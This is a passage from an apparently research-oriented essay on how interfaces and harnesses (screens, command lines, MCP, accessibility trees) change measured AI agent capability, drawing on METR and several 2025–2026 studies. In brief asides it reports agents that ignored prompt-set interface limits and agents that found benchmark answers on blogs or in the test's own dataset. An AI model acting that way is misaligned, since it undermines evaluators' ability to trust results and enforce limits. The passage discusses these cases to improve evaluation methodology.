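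It matters that the model is unchanged, because training can create an ability as well as uncover one. A pass after training therefore does not show what the model could do before. METR's guidelines still count a failure as spurious if a small amount of extra training removes it, which is sensible for judging future danger. Hints in the prompt raise a similar problem. METR accepts facts that an evaluator could give the model on every task, such as today's date or how the tools work, but treats a failure as real if the model needs a hint that helps with only one task.

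The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to succeed by luck. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that evaluators usually report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether such a model "can do the task" depends on how many attempts its user can make and whether anyone can identify a successful one.

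It is often hard to judge whether the easier interface has done part of the task for the agent, for instance by listing only the facts that matter. The most serious objection is to the remaining premise, that the harder interface's other requirements are not part of the ability being tested.

### Is using the screen part of the ability?

Software designers convey information through position, colour and small icons, and they expect users to notice it. Much of the skill of using a program is seeing that a field has turned red or that a button is greyed out. On this view, a model that can change an address only when working from a labelled list lacks an ability that any office worker has, and treating the screen as a mere obstacle excuses a real weakness.

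Hu and Frank distinguish the difficulty of a task itself from task demands. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers increase the difficulty, whereas putting the sum in a story about apples changes the task demands. Which is which depends on what the test is meant to measure. In a reading comprehension test, understanding the story would be part of the ability being tested, and the sum would be the added demand. Likewise, reading a screen is a task demand if the claim is that a model can plan a refund, but part of the ability if the claim is that it can do an office job on ordinary software. The ARC Prize Foundation's rules on which harnesses count towards its official scores raise the same question of what the test is meant to measure.

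A stronger version of the objection, which a choice of words does not answer, is that perception and planning may not be cleanly separable. When a person looks at a crowded page, deciding what deserves attention is already part of planning. If the model instead gets a text description in which someone has picked out the relevant facts, it no longer has to make that decision. Passing the test would then show that the model can plan once it has the relevant facts, but not whether it could have found them.

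It may also be unclear whether an ability belongs to the model or to the model together with its harness, a question van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) raise in *Agentic Large Language Models*. They give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where explicit reasoning and checking steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They compare a harness to a notebook that its owner always consults, which on one philosophical view is part of the owner's thinking. If an easier interface adds such checking steps, a pass shows an ability of the combined system. That may be all a buyer cares about, but a researcher who wants to describe the model also has to test the same steps with the harder interface.

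### How hard must a tester try?

The other objection is that METR's rule for spurious failures refers to a "relatively small amount" of training data or work on the scaffold without giving a figure. A repair that takes an outside evaluator a month might take the developer an afternoon. To address this, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong.

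Modest effort is sometimes not enough. Kirgis and colleagues cite analyses in which errors in using tools accounted for half or more of an agent's failed tasks, though some of those errors were presumably the models' own. In other analyses they cite, supplying a missing tool often raised performance by over 10%. They also report that in tests of cyberattacks, performance kept rising as agents received more tokens, over several orders of magnitude, so any fixed limit would have stopped the agents while their performance was still rising.

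More work on the harness does not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its own general-purpose scaffolds with two products that Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. Across many random resamples of METR's data, Claude Code beat METR's simplest scaffold 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex won only 14.5% of the time. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

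The comparison covers two models, both since superseded, on software tasks. METR points out that people normally use these products interactively, whereas its agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Given these limits, the result does not show that harnesses are unimportant, but it does count against assuming that a better harness would have fixed every failure. Anyone who blames the harness for a particular failure should be able to say what a better one would change, and then test it.

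### Why success counts for more than failure

Both objections concern what a success proves, but failures are even weaker evidence. An interface is fair if it shows and allows what the task requires without doing it for the model. A model has the ability if it can succeed through at least one fair interface within some budget, so one sound success is enough to establish it. To show that the model lacks the ability, a tester would have to rule out every fair interface, including those that nobody has built yet.

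van Duijn and colleagues remark that a single success doesn't establish a capacity any more than a single failure disproves it, and Millière and Rathkopf likewise treat both as evidence that later findings can overturn. They are right that successes can mislead. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents in security tests that found the answers on blogs, and web agents that navigated to the test's own published dataset. But a tester can look for memorised answers, leaks, lucky guesses and faulty verifiers in the record of the run and by repeating it with new details. The doubts about a failure include every interface that the tester has not tried, and no record of the run can remove those.

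Failures are still evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has the ability or lacks it. Suppose also that a model with the ability would pass through any one fair interface 70% of the time, and a model without it never would. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 23%, and three independent failures lower it to under 3%, though no number of failures lowers it to zero. The three-failure figure depends heavily on the failures being independent. If the tester builds all three interfaces from the same faulty page description, the second and third failures add almost no evidence. Nim's failure to learn grammar was informative because signing, unlike more English lessons, avoided the most obvious obstacle to speech.

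A capability claim should name the task, the interface and the budget. "The model can't change a delivery address" is a poor way to report a set of failed runs, and "the model can" is not much better for successes. Failures can refute a more specific claim, such as "From screenshots, with mouse and keyboard and at most 50 steps, this model changes the address in at least nine attempts out of ten." If the model fails in 10 of 20 such attempts, that claim is almost certainly false, however well the model might do with a labelled list.

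METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much a model's measured time horizon can depend on the scaffold. The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold and up to 32 million tokens per attempt. METR's preliminary estimate with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks, was less than an hour.

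## Comparing interfaces on the same task

In a matched comparison, the tester runs one model on one set of tasks through two interfaces, keeps everything else the same, and subtracts one result from the other to isolate the interface's effect. The gap between METR's two time horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because the sets of tasks also differed slightly.

For a model *m*, a task set *T* and two interfaces *A* and *B*, the interface effect is

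Δ(*m*, *T*) = *S*(*m*, *T*, *A*) − *S*(*m*, *T*, *B*)

where *S* is the pass rate, or the average score if the test gives partial credit. If the tester runs each task several times, it is best to average the runs of each task first. With *N* tasks, and *s*ᵢ as the average result on task *i*, the effect is then

Δ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ(*A*) − *s*ᵢ(*B*))

so a task with ten runs counts no more than a task with two.

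A small average difference between two interfaces can hide large effects in both directions. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks through *A* and 50 through *B*. It might pass the same 50 through both and ten more through *A*, or it might pass 15 through both, 45 only through *A* and 35 only through *B*. The difference is 10 points in both cases, but in the second, each interface may be preventing the model from doing dozens of tasks that it can do through the other.

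### What has to stay the same

Both conditions must use the same model version and settings. Each task must have the same wording, starting state and verifier, and the agent must have the same background facts and limits on steps and tokens. The rest of the harness, such as its memory and its rule for retrying after an error, must also match.

Both interfaces must also offer exactly the same operations if the tester wants to know whether the form of a command matters. To measure how a missing command affects performance, the tester has to vary the operations.

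Few published comparisons meet these conditions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GUI vs. CLI* that tests for agents that use screens and tests for agents that use commands usually differ in their programs, starting states, verifiers and permitted actions all at once.

Even when agents do the same tasks, differences other than the interface can affect their scores. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) gave four models the same 91 shopping tasks in four simulated web shops. Agents that browsed the shops' pages scored 0.67 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing products. Agents with three other interfaces scored between 0.75 and 0.77. But the browsing agents used each shop's own search box, while the others had a search engine that matched products by meaning, so some of the gap may come from the better search.

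Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for coding agents in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. New tools for these agents often add an ability and change the interface at the same time. When the researchers kept abilities similar across six interface designs, agents solved similar shares of problems with each, though cost and consistency differed.

An agent may also ignore the interface it is supposed to use. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared typed commands with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which services offer agents a list of named tools. In an early experiment, all 21 runs had the MCP tools connected, but only six used only those tools, and another six used only typed commands. Naming the required interface in the prompt made little difference. Removing the login details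 for the other interface worked better. All 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls then used only the command line, but two of the 17 recorded MCP runs never called an MCP tool.

A set-up mistake caused one failure that looked like evidence against MCP. A configuration file passed the name of a password instead of the password itself, so the service rejected every call. The cost and partial score looked ordinary, and the agent mentioned the problem only in its closing message. After the researchers corrected the file, the agent completed the task in all three repeat runs.

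Chance variation also makes interfaces hard to compare. When Alier Forment and colleagues repeated identical set-ups, the highest token count was typically about 1.5 times the lowest. In 13 matched pairs, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as typed commands, but nine of the 13 ratios were close enough to 1 for ordinary variation to explain them. They therefore called the token comparison inconclusive. In their main experiment, each interface failed in three of 19 runs.

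### Desktop tasks by screen and by command

Zhou and colleagues ran the most thorough matched comparison of screens and commands, using 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs, including the audio editor Audacity, the diagram editor draw.io and the Chrome browser. The tasks started from a collection described in *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The OpenComputer verifiers agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 sampled tasks.

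Zhou and colleagues chose programs for which an open-source project, CLI-Anything, already supplied commands. They rewrote instructions that had explained which menus to open so that they described only the desired result. For example, one task asks for three audio tracks called Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order, without saying how to create them. They also removed tasks that made sense through only one interface, added others to balance the set, and checked the final set by hand.

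They also restricted what each agent could do. The GUI agent received screenshots and could only click, drag, scroll, type and press keys. The CLI agent had to make all changes through the supplied commands. It could read files to check its work but was not allowed to edit them with a script, because that would have tested its general coding ability. The prompts set these limits, and judging by how Alier Forment and colleagues' agents behaved, that is a weaker safeguard than removing access.

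| Model | GUI pass rate | CLI pass rate | GUI minus CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | +34.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | +31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | +23.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | unknown |

The study highlights a 10.9-point gap between its best GUI agent (59.1%) and its best CLI agent (48.2%). These agents ran on different models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 respectively, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. For the three models tested with both interfaces, the gap is two to three times as large. These comparisons also differ in more than the interface, because the CLI agents ran inside Codex and Claude Code, coding products with their own harnesses.

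With the same commands, GPT-5.5 passed 212 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 107. GPT-5.5 therefore passed at least 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed, so the commands were sufficient for those tasks. GPT-5.4 was worse at finding or combining the available commands, or less lucky.

The effect of the interface also varied by type of program. GPT-5.4 passed 88.2% of web tasks through the screen and none through commands. It did better through commands on computer-aided design (CAD) and other 3D tasks, passing 61.2%, compared with 46.9% through the screen.

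Two tasks help explain why. One was to draw a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled boxes and connecting lines. Every CLI agent passed because the commands for draw.io could create those elements directly. Every GUI agent failed, and in the runs described, GUI agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram still missing. The other task was to add four chapter labels to an Audacity project. Every GUI agent passed by using the program's menus, but every CLI agent failed because the commands did not reliably save labels to the project file.

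Identical instructions don't always give GUI and CLI agents the same information. In one FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere and label it "Planet". The GUI automatically gives a new sphere the internal name "Sphere", and the verifier looked for that name. A CLI agent created the sphere with "Planet" as its internal name and failed every check on the sphere, although the instructions didn't specify an internal name.

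The size of the gap probably depends on the restrictions too. In an earlier comparison, Wei and colleagues let the CLI agent write its own scripts. Sonnet 4.6 passed 73.0% of 343 tasks through the screen and 67.2% with commands and scripts, a gap of 5.8 points, compared with 23.9 in the later study. The two studies used different sets of tasks, so scripting may not explain the whole difference.

### What repairing the commands recovered

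To find out how many CLI failures came from missing or faulty commands, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair them. GPT-5.5 compared every item that the verifiers check, such as the name of a track in a saved file, with the commands' code. The original commands could reliably produce only 37.6% of these items. GPT-5.5 then added or corrected commands until tests showed that they could produce all of them.

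With the repaired commands, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. It had previously failed 51.8% of the tasks, so the repair recovered

(69.3 − 48.2) / 51.8 = 21.1 / 51.8 ≈ 41%

of the failures. In whole tasks, passes went from 212 to 305, a gain of 93 out of 228 failures. This is a net figure, because some results got worse. The agent passed three fewer tasks with text documents and two fewer with spreadsheets, which could be side effects of the repair or chance. Web tasks stayed at 35.3%.

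The researchers also read 80 randomly chosen CLI failures from before the repair and gave each one main cause. They blamed 75 (93.8%) on the commands. Sampling error can't explain the gap between this and the 41%, because a sample of 80 puts the share of failures labeled this way between about 86% and 97%.

The two figures measure different things, since a label records what the reader judged to be the main obstacle in a run, while a repair shows whether the agent passes once that obstacle is gone. For example, a web shop agent might have no command for saving an address and also have confused the billing address with the delivery address. A reader might reasonably blame the missing command, but adding it would only let the agent save the wrong address.

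The category was also broad, covering commands that did not exist, commands that behaved differently from their documentation, and settings that the agent could not observe. For example, one agent had to change Audacity's default sample format, found no command for it, and changed a different setting with a plausible name. The tests after the repair showed only that the commands could produce each required item, not that an agent would choose the right commands and use them in the right order.

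A failure is an interface failure if the same model would have passed with an adequate interface, so the repair is better evidence than the labels. Its estimate of 41% is still imprecise. The true share is higher if some of the repaired commands were still hard to use, and lower if some of them did part of the task for the agent.

Zhou and colleagues call the 69.3% a diagnostic upper bound because GPT-5.5 had access to what the verifiers check and could fix the commands to cover those details. Someone writing commands for Audacity would not normally know which details a future test will check. The result therefore estimates how well the agent does when the commands cover everything in this test, which is probably better than it would do with new commands on new tasks. It is not a mathematical maximum, since keeping the original commands for documents and spreadsheets would have given 310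 passes, or 70.5%.

The 69.3% also doesn't show that commands are better than screens, because the GUI agent received no comparable help. Zhou and colleagues did try a milder form of help on 176 GUI tasks, adding step-by-step directions to the instructions. GPT-5.4 passed only one more task, raising its pass rate from 59.7% to 60.2%, though the average time fell by 21%. Yet they had labelled 61.3% of sampled GUI failures as failures to carry out the right sequence of steps. Knowing the sequence was evidently not enough, because the agent still had to find each control and keep track of what it had done.

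### The same operations in two formats

In the comparison of screens and commands, the agents differed in both what they could do and how they did it. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) kept the available operations identical in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. Their method, Matched Interface Comparison and Analysis (MICA), automatically writes one list of operations in two formats, one styled after MCP and the other after a command line.

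For example, an agent in a simulated house may want to walk to a desk. In the MCP format it writes a structured record that names the tool "go" and gives "desk 1" as the destination. In the CLI format it writes

`bench alfworld go --destination 'desk 1'`

The harness translates both into the same internal action, *a*, and from there on the same code checks and carries it out. The researchers tested that each action survives being written out and read back in either format:

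*D*_MCP(Render_MCP(*a*)) ≡ *a* ≡ *D*_CLI(Render_CLI(*a*))

Here "Render" writes the action in a format and *D* reads it back. If this holds for every action, the two interfaces allow the same actions.

The comparison covered six models and 334 tasks in three text-based environments. ALFWorld has household chores, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ScienceWorld has simple science experiments. Each pair of runs, one through MCP and one through a CLI, used the same model, starting state, public information, settings and budget. The table shows the MCP score minus the CLI score, in points out of 100.

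| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −3.0 | +5.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9.7 | −2.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −36.6 | +4.9 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.5 | +4.1 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | −3.7 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +10.4 | −1.2 | +2.8 |

MCP did better in eight of the 18 cases and CLI in ten. CLI's average lead was only 1.6 points, but in ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B scored 56.7 with CLI and 20.1 with MCP. In WebShop the order was reversed, with 64.4 for MCP and 59.5 for CLI.

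Many of the smaller differences could be chance. If two interfaces give different pass/fail results on 30 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so an effect of 4 or 5 points is weak evidence. The ALFWorld difference is far larger, at 27 passes against 76 out of 134 tasks. The reversal in WebShop is less certain, although Qwen3-14B's rate of full task completion (35% with MCP, 22% with CLI) differed more than its score did.

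Qwen3-14B scored 62.7 with ALFWorld's original text format, so a tester who had seen only the MCP result would have badly underestimated what it could do there. The MCP version hid no information and blocked no action, so success was still possible. But using the MCP format was itself a task demand, which lowered the model's score a great deal in ALFWorld and apparently not at all in another environment.

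A model's size is not a safe guide to how much a format will hurt it. In ALFWorld, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 3.0 points with MCP and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 36.6, while the largest of the four gained. Hu and Frank's finding that demanding test methods penalise small models most would suggest the largest effect for the smallest model.

### Presentation, realization and feedback

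Shi and colleagues divide an interface into three parts. Presentation is how the interface describes the available actions to the model. Realization is the format the model must use to write its choice, together with the program that reads it. Feedback is how the interface reports results and errors.

To separate them, the researchers stopped runs at 338 points and tried all eight combinations of MCP and CLI components at each one. They asked the model for its next action eight times per combination, always from the same situation, which gave 21,632 responses.

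Realization had the largest effects in several cases. For Qwen3-32B in ALFWorld, changing only the realization from MCP to CLI raised the share of unreadable responses from 1% to 87%. The effect of changing one component often depended on the other two.

The 87% comes from an experiment that used selected situations, more random sampling and, in the mixed conditions, a history rewritten to fit the combination. In ordinary runs with the complete CLI interface in ALFWorld, only 5.7% of Qwen3-32B's attempts failed for any reason, and the model scored 73.9. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which component a model is sensitive to than of how often the model fails.

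A small difference early in a run can change the rest of it. In one pair of WebShop runs, the agent had to find a men's dress shirt. The CLI agent put its search phrase in single quotation marks, so the harness parsed the apostrophe in "men's" as the end of the phrase and rejected the command. The agent tried again with "mens". The MCP agent's first search went through. The runs then diverged, and the MCP agent completed the task while the CLI agent ran out of steps.

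Shi and colleagues call the point where such a pair separates the first consequential divergence. They describe each step by the action chosen, any failure and the stage at which it happened, the result, and any recovery. If *b* is this description, the divergence comes at

*t*\* = min{*t* : *b*ₜ(MCP) ≢ *b*ₜ(CLI)}

Differences in wording don't count if both responses specify the same action and have the same result. Before *t*\*, the two agents are in equivalent situations, so a tester can compare their choices directly. After it, their histories differ and their situations often do too, so a later difference may be a consequence of the first one rather than a new effect of the interface.

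Of the 2,004 pairs, 1,889 (94.3%) diverged, usually near the beginning. In most of these pairs, the first difference was in the action chosen rather than in whether the model wrote it correctly, which is evidence that a format can influence which action a model chooses. The 94.3% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two runs through the same interface can also diverge after a trivial change in the prompt. Divergence also doesn't always change the outcome. In one ScienceWorld pair, the agents described an orange seed differently, later made the same choice, and both completed the task.

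### Repairing the expression of an action

If a model chose a sensible action and only wrote it badly, it should be possible to correct the writing and leave the choice alone. Shi and colleagues built a procedure for this called Decoupled Action Realization and Targeted Repair (DART). It starts when an action fails and the environment has not changed:

1. The model chooses an action and writes it in a neutral format, as the name of an operation and its arguments.
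2. The harness checks that the action is valid and fixes it, so that the model can no longer change it.
3. The model writes this fixed action in the MCP or CLI format, and the harness accepts it only if it means exactly the same thing.
4. If the harness rejects it, the model gets one chance to correct the format.

In one WebShop task, the agent had to select a cushion size written as 18''x18''. Its command omitted the quotation marks, so the harness searched for a button called 18x18 and found none. DART kept the choice of button and asked for the command again. The first new command also omitted the marks, but the corrected one included them, and the agent went on to buy the cushion.

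The researchers tested DART only on Gemini-2.5-Flash. In ALFWorld, DART raised the score by 9.0 points with MCP and 1.5 with CLI. The gains with MCP and CLI, respectively, were 4.4 and 0.8 points in WebShop, and 5.3 and 6.7 in ScienceWorld.

These gains do not measure how many failures came from bad expression alone, because DART's first step asks the model to choose an action again, and the second choice may simply be better. According to the prompt, the failed text does not establish what the model originally intended. Between 71% and 100% of the interventions succeeded at step 3. Only four in the whole experiment reached step 4, where the model corrects a fixed action, and three of those worked. A cleaner test would compare DART with an agent that also chooses again in the neutral format but can then change that choice.

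### Why a constant correction fails

Testers can't correct for an interface by adding a fixed number of points to a score, because Δ varies across models and sets of tasks. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B scored 36.6 points lower with MCP than with CLI. Adding 36.6 to Gemini-2.5-Flash's MCP score of 67.2 would predict a CLI score of 103.8 out of 100, but its actual CLI score was 56.7. Adding 36.6 to Qwen3-14B's own MCP score in WebShop would predict 101.0, but its actual CLI score was 59.5. A different scale, such as log odds, would avoid impossible scores, but no constant would be right on any scale because the effect changes sign.

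The interface can also change how models rank. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-14B tied for third among the six models with CLI but came last with MCP, behind models about a third and just over half its size.

More capable models may be less sensitive to the choice of interface. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave Gemini Flash models the same software operations through either a GUI or text commands. They compared scores on four tasks, including navigating a 3D scene and marking objects in videos. The GUI scores differed from the text scores by +1.3, −4.0, +1.4 and −1.2 points. They expect sufficiently capable agents to do equally well with either interface, and cite earlier work in which the gap narrowed from one generation of Claude models to the next.

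They had built the software themselves, however, and both versions could do the same things. A better model may click more accurately and make fewer mistakes with quotation marks, but it can't use a command that doesn't exist. Whether an interface effect shrinks as models improve therefore depends on its cause, and a tester who needs to know its size has to measure it again for the new model and the tasks being tested.

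## Replacing the screen with text or direct state access

To test whether an agent failed because it could not read the screen, a tester can replace the screen with a text description. If the web shop's agent fails with screenshots but saves the address when given the line "41, button, Save address", its problem was probably reading the page. The strength of this evidence depends on the description, which may omit something the task needs or include something that a person using the screen would have to work out.

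### Four ways to turn a screen into text

One source of text is the accessibility tree, which Wang, Li and Chen (2026) describe for Windows in *From Imperative to Declarative*. Programs register their controls with UI Automation, a service that recognises 41 types of control, such as buttons and list items, and 34 patterns of use, such as scrolling and selecting. A harness reads this record, turns it into a labelled list and sends the list to the model. The model returns a label, and the harness operates the matching control.

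When an accessibility tree replaces the screenshot, the model no longer has to read small print or give the position of a click. But it loses colours, pictures and much of the layout, and for some programs it gets nothing. Many programs from the Windows XP era don't support UI Automation, and video games and specialised graphics software often draw their own controls without registering them. The tree can also contain more than the screen. An Excel cell may show only the first words of a long text, while the tree contains all of it.

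Another method lists the objects in a scene with their coordinates. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness that turns a puzzle board into entries such as "Box at (2,3)" and "Wall at (4,5)". The model doesn't have to recognise a box or judge where it is. Whoever writes the list decides which objects to include and what to call them.

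A harness can also read values from a program's memory, such as a ball's exact position or a character's remaining health, as harnesses for Pokémon have done. This is direct state access, which means giving the model the program's internal record of the situation, with or without the screen. Zhang and colleagues' object lists also count, because the harness takes them from the game's data, not from the picture.

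Purpose-built commands change both what the model sees and what it can do. Interfaces designed for models go back at least to SWE-agent, a 2024 coding agent whose developers introduced the term "agent-computer interface". SWE-agent gives the model special commands for jobs such as editing files and searching code, instead of a text editor made for programmers.

| Method | Demand it removes | What it discards | What it adds |
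|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Reading the screen and placing clicks | Colours, pictures, unregistered controls | Hidden text and off-screen controls |
| Object list with coordinates | Recognising and locating objects | Appearance, and any object not on the list | Names, and a choice of what matters |
| Values from memory | Estimating those values by eye | Everything the tester did not read out | Exact numbers, and possibly hidden facts |
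| Purpose-built commands | Menus, dragging and clicking | Operations that have no command | New operations, some of which combine several steps |

The source of a description limits what a pass can prove. In the symbols used earlier, the environment's state *e* produces the raw signal *x*, here the picture on the screen, and the harness turns that into the observation *o*. If the harness computes the description from the picture alone,

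*o* = *f*(*x*)

then the description can't contain any fact about the current state that was missing from the picture. If the model passes, the facts it needed were on the screen, unless the programmer built knowledge of the task into *f*. If the harness computes the description from the internal record,

*o* = *g*(*e*)

it may include privileged information, which means facts that a person using the ordinary interface would not receive. In a card game, for example, *g* could reveal the opponent's hand. A pass would then show that the model can use the facts, but not that anyone could have found them on the screen.

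### Coding with and without direct tools

In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested agents on 300 tasks in VS Code, a code editor. The tasks were of 15 kinds, including fixing bugs, rebuilding a web page from a picture and changing the editor's settings. Some agents worked only through the screen, using a mouse, a keyboard and screenshots with numbered marks on the buttons and fields. Others could also edit files and run commands directly.

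The best model, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, averaged 22.9% through the screen alone (the results table has 22.3%) and 50.7% with the direct tools. A specialised coding agent from the SWE-agent project scored 48.8% with the same model. This agent acted only through text commands, but its prompt included any images a task required. Working only through the screen therefore lost the model more than half of the points that the coding agent scored.

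The clearest case is HumanEval, an older test in which the model completes short functions. Agents limited to the screen scored 25%, while agents with direct tools scored 100% without using the screen. The programming was the same in both conditions, so the screen-only agents mostly failed at getting code into the editor. The comparison holds even if the models memorised HumanEval's answers, which have been public for years, because the screen-only agents would then have failed to enter answers they already knew.

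The tools made little difference on tasks about the editor itself, such as changing settings, installing extensions and measuring a program's speed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% on these tasks through the screen and 38.3% with the tools. For the settings tasks, agents with tools still worked entirely through the screen. The similar scores make it less likely that the large gains on other tasks came from a general benefit of the set-up with tools, such as a better prompt.

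The gap of about 28 points still reflects more than the difficulty of seeing the screen. Agents with direct tools could run any program from the command line, which gave them extra operations as well as removing the need for clicks. They received screenshots only on request, while the other agents received one every turn. All agents had a limit of 20 steps, but an edit that takes one command can take many clicks and keystrokes.

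This result seems to conflict with the desktop comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 did far better through the screen than through commands. Much of the difference arises because replacing a screen with commands helps only to the extent that the commands cover the task. A general command line can change almost anything in a text file, while the original commands in the desktop study covered well under half of what the verifiers checked.

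Aggarwal and Welleck also tried giving agents more specialised tools, such as one that returned a preview of a finished web page. The agents could have obtained each result through the editor's ordinary functions. On rebuilding web pages from pictures, agents scored 23.5% through the screen, 48.1% with file and command tools and 79.5% with the specialised tools. On recreating charts, they scored 2.7%, 25.3% and 61.6% respectively. The specialised tools removed more clicking, but they also meant that the agent didn't have to work out for itself that a preview would be useful.

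A hint sometimes had a similar effect without any new tool. Claude scored 25% on tasks that involved renaming or moving parts of a program, and 75% when the instructions told it to use the editor's own rename and move functions. The functions were available both times, so the lower score reflected a failure to look for them or to think of using them.

These models are now old, and the gap was already shrinking when Aggarwal and Welleck measured it, from 35.0 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 27.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, released about seven months later. The gaps were small for the Gemini Flash models in their later study, described above, but that study used different software.

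### Naming a control instead of finding it

To make the background of every slide blue in PowerPoint, a user clicks "Design", "Format Background", "Solid fill", "Fill Color", "Blue" and "Apply to All". Wang and colleagues built an interface in which the model specifies only "Blue" and "Apply to All", and ordinary software works out the other clicks. They call it declarative because the model specifies the result instead of the steps. The model can also set a scroll bar to 80% without dragging it.

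The software needs a map of the menus, which a program makes by clicking through the controls in Word, Excel or PowerPoint and recording which new controls each click reveals. The same control can have different effects depending on the route taken to reach it. For example, "Blue" may colour the text or only its underline. The researchers therefore convert the map into a form in which each entry has exactly one route. Mapping took under three hours of computer time per application, plus about a day and a half of human work.

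The researchers tested the interface on 27 Office tasks with three runs each. The comparison agent lacked the new commands but already received a labelled list of controls from the accessibility tree, so the experiment did not compare pixels with text. As a control, the researchers gave a third agent the menu map without the commands.

| Model | Ordinary agent | With the menu map only | With the map and new commands |
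|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.4% | 42.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 23.5% | not tested | 40.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.3% | 23.5% | 43.2% |

GPT-5 did no better in the control, which gave it a map of where Office keeps its functions. It passed 36 of 81 runs without the map and 34 with it, a difference that chance easily explains. With the commands, it passed 60. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that step-by-step directions helped GPT-5.4 with only one more desktop task. Both results suggest that these models had more trouble carrying out a sequence of clicks than knowing which clicks to make.

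GPT-5-mini passed 14 runs without the map and 19 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has learned less about the menus, so a map helps it more. That is plausible, but five extra passes on 27 repeated tasks are weak evidence.

The new interface had commands for reaching a button, selecting text and setting scroll bars, and before each turn it sent the model the contents of items such as spreadsheet cells. The control removed all of these at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the commands for reaching a button. Some of the gain may have come from better access to the data.

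The researchers' analysis of the failures fits their explanation, although it relied partly on the model's own summary of its reasoning. Of the ordinary agent's 45 failures with GPT-5, they attributed 14 to trouble finding and reaching controls and 7 to complex actions such as dragging. With the new interface there were 21 failures, and they attributed only 4 to such mechanical causes. Nine of the 21 involved ambiguous instructions, a fault in the test that neither a better interface nor a better model would necessarily fix.

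Whether the interface does part of the task depends on what claim the score is used to support. The model still has to decide that the background should be blue on every slide, but the interface handles the menu navigation, which an employer would normally expect an office worker to manage. The 74.1% is therefore good evidence of how well GPT-5 plans changes to a document, but poor evidence of how well it operates PowerPoint.

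### Replies that explain what went wrong

Replacing a screen with text can create new interface failures. In the household simulation ALFWorld, an agent that attempts an invalid action gets the reply "Nothing happens". Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* that the reply is the same whether the agent is in the wrong place or the object isn't there. Agents sometimes take it to mean that a container is empty. As with the payment agent's timeout message, the agent can't tell from the reply which of several situations it is in, though each calls for a different next action.

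Liu and colleagues used language models to study failed training runs, identify such confusions and write a program that sits between the agent and the simulation. The program states hidden rules at the start, for example that the agent must go to a container before opening it. It also replaces vague replies with explanations. On separate test tasks, it raised the success rate of agents using GPT-4.1 from 73.88% to 93.28%, which removed

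(93.28 − 73.88) / (100 − 73.88) ≈ 74%

of the failures. With a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain across five agent designs was 45.67 percentage points in ALFWorld, but only about 6.6 points in the simulated shop WebShop.

The added program did not choose actions for the agent. The researchers checked all 87 places where their generated programs pass an action to an environment and found none that substituted a different action. But the program did state the rule about containers, which an agent could have discovered by trial and error. Stating the rule repairs the interface if the test is meant to measure planning in a house with known rules, but it gives away some of the answers if the test is meant to measure how well an agent learns an unfamiliar world.

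### Describing a game in words

*V-MAGE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five video games, including Pong and Flappy Bird. The games paused while a model produced its response, so slow responses did not lower its score. Five people new to the games played under the same conditions. On two simple levels, the researchers also gave the models a text description of the game state.

| Player | Pong, no text | Pong, with text | Flappy Bird, no text | Flappy Bird, with text |
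|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.35 | 2.17 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 2.39 |
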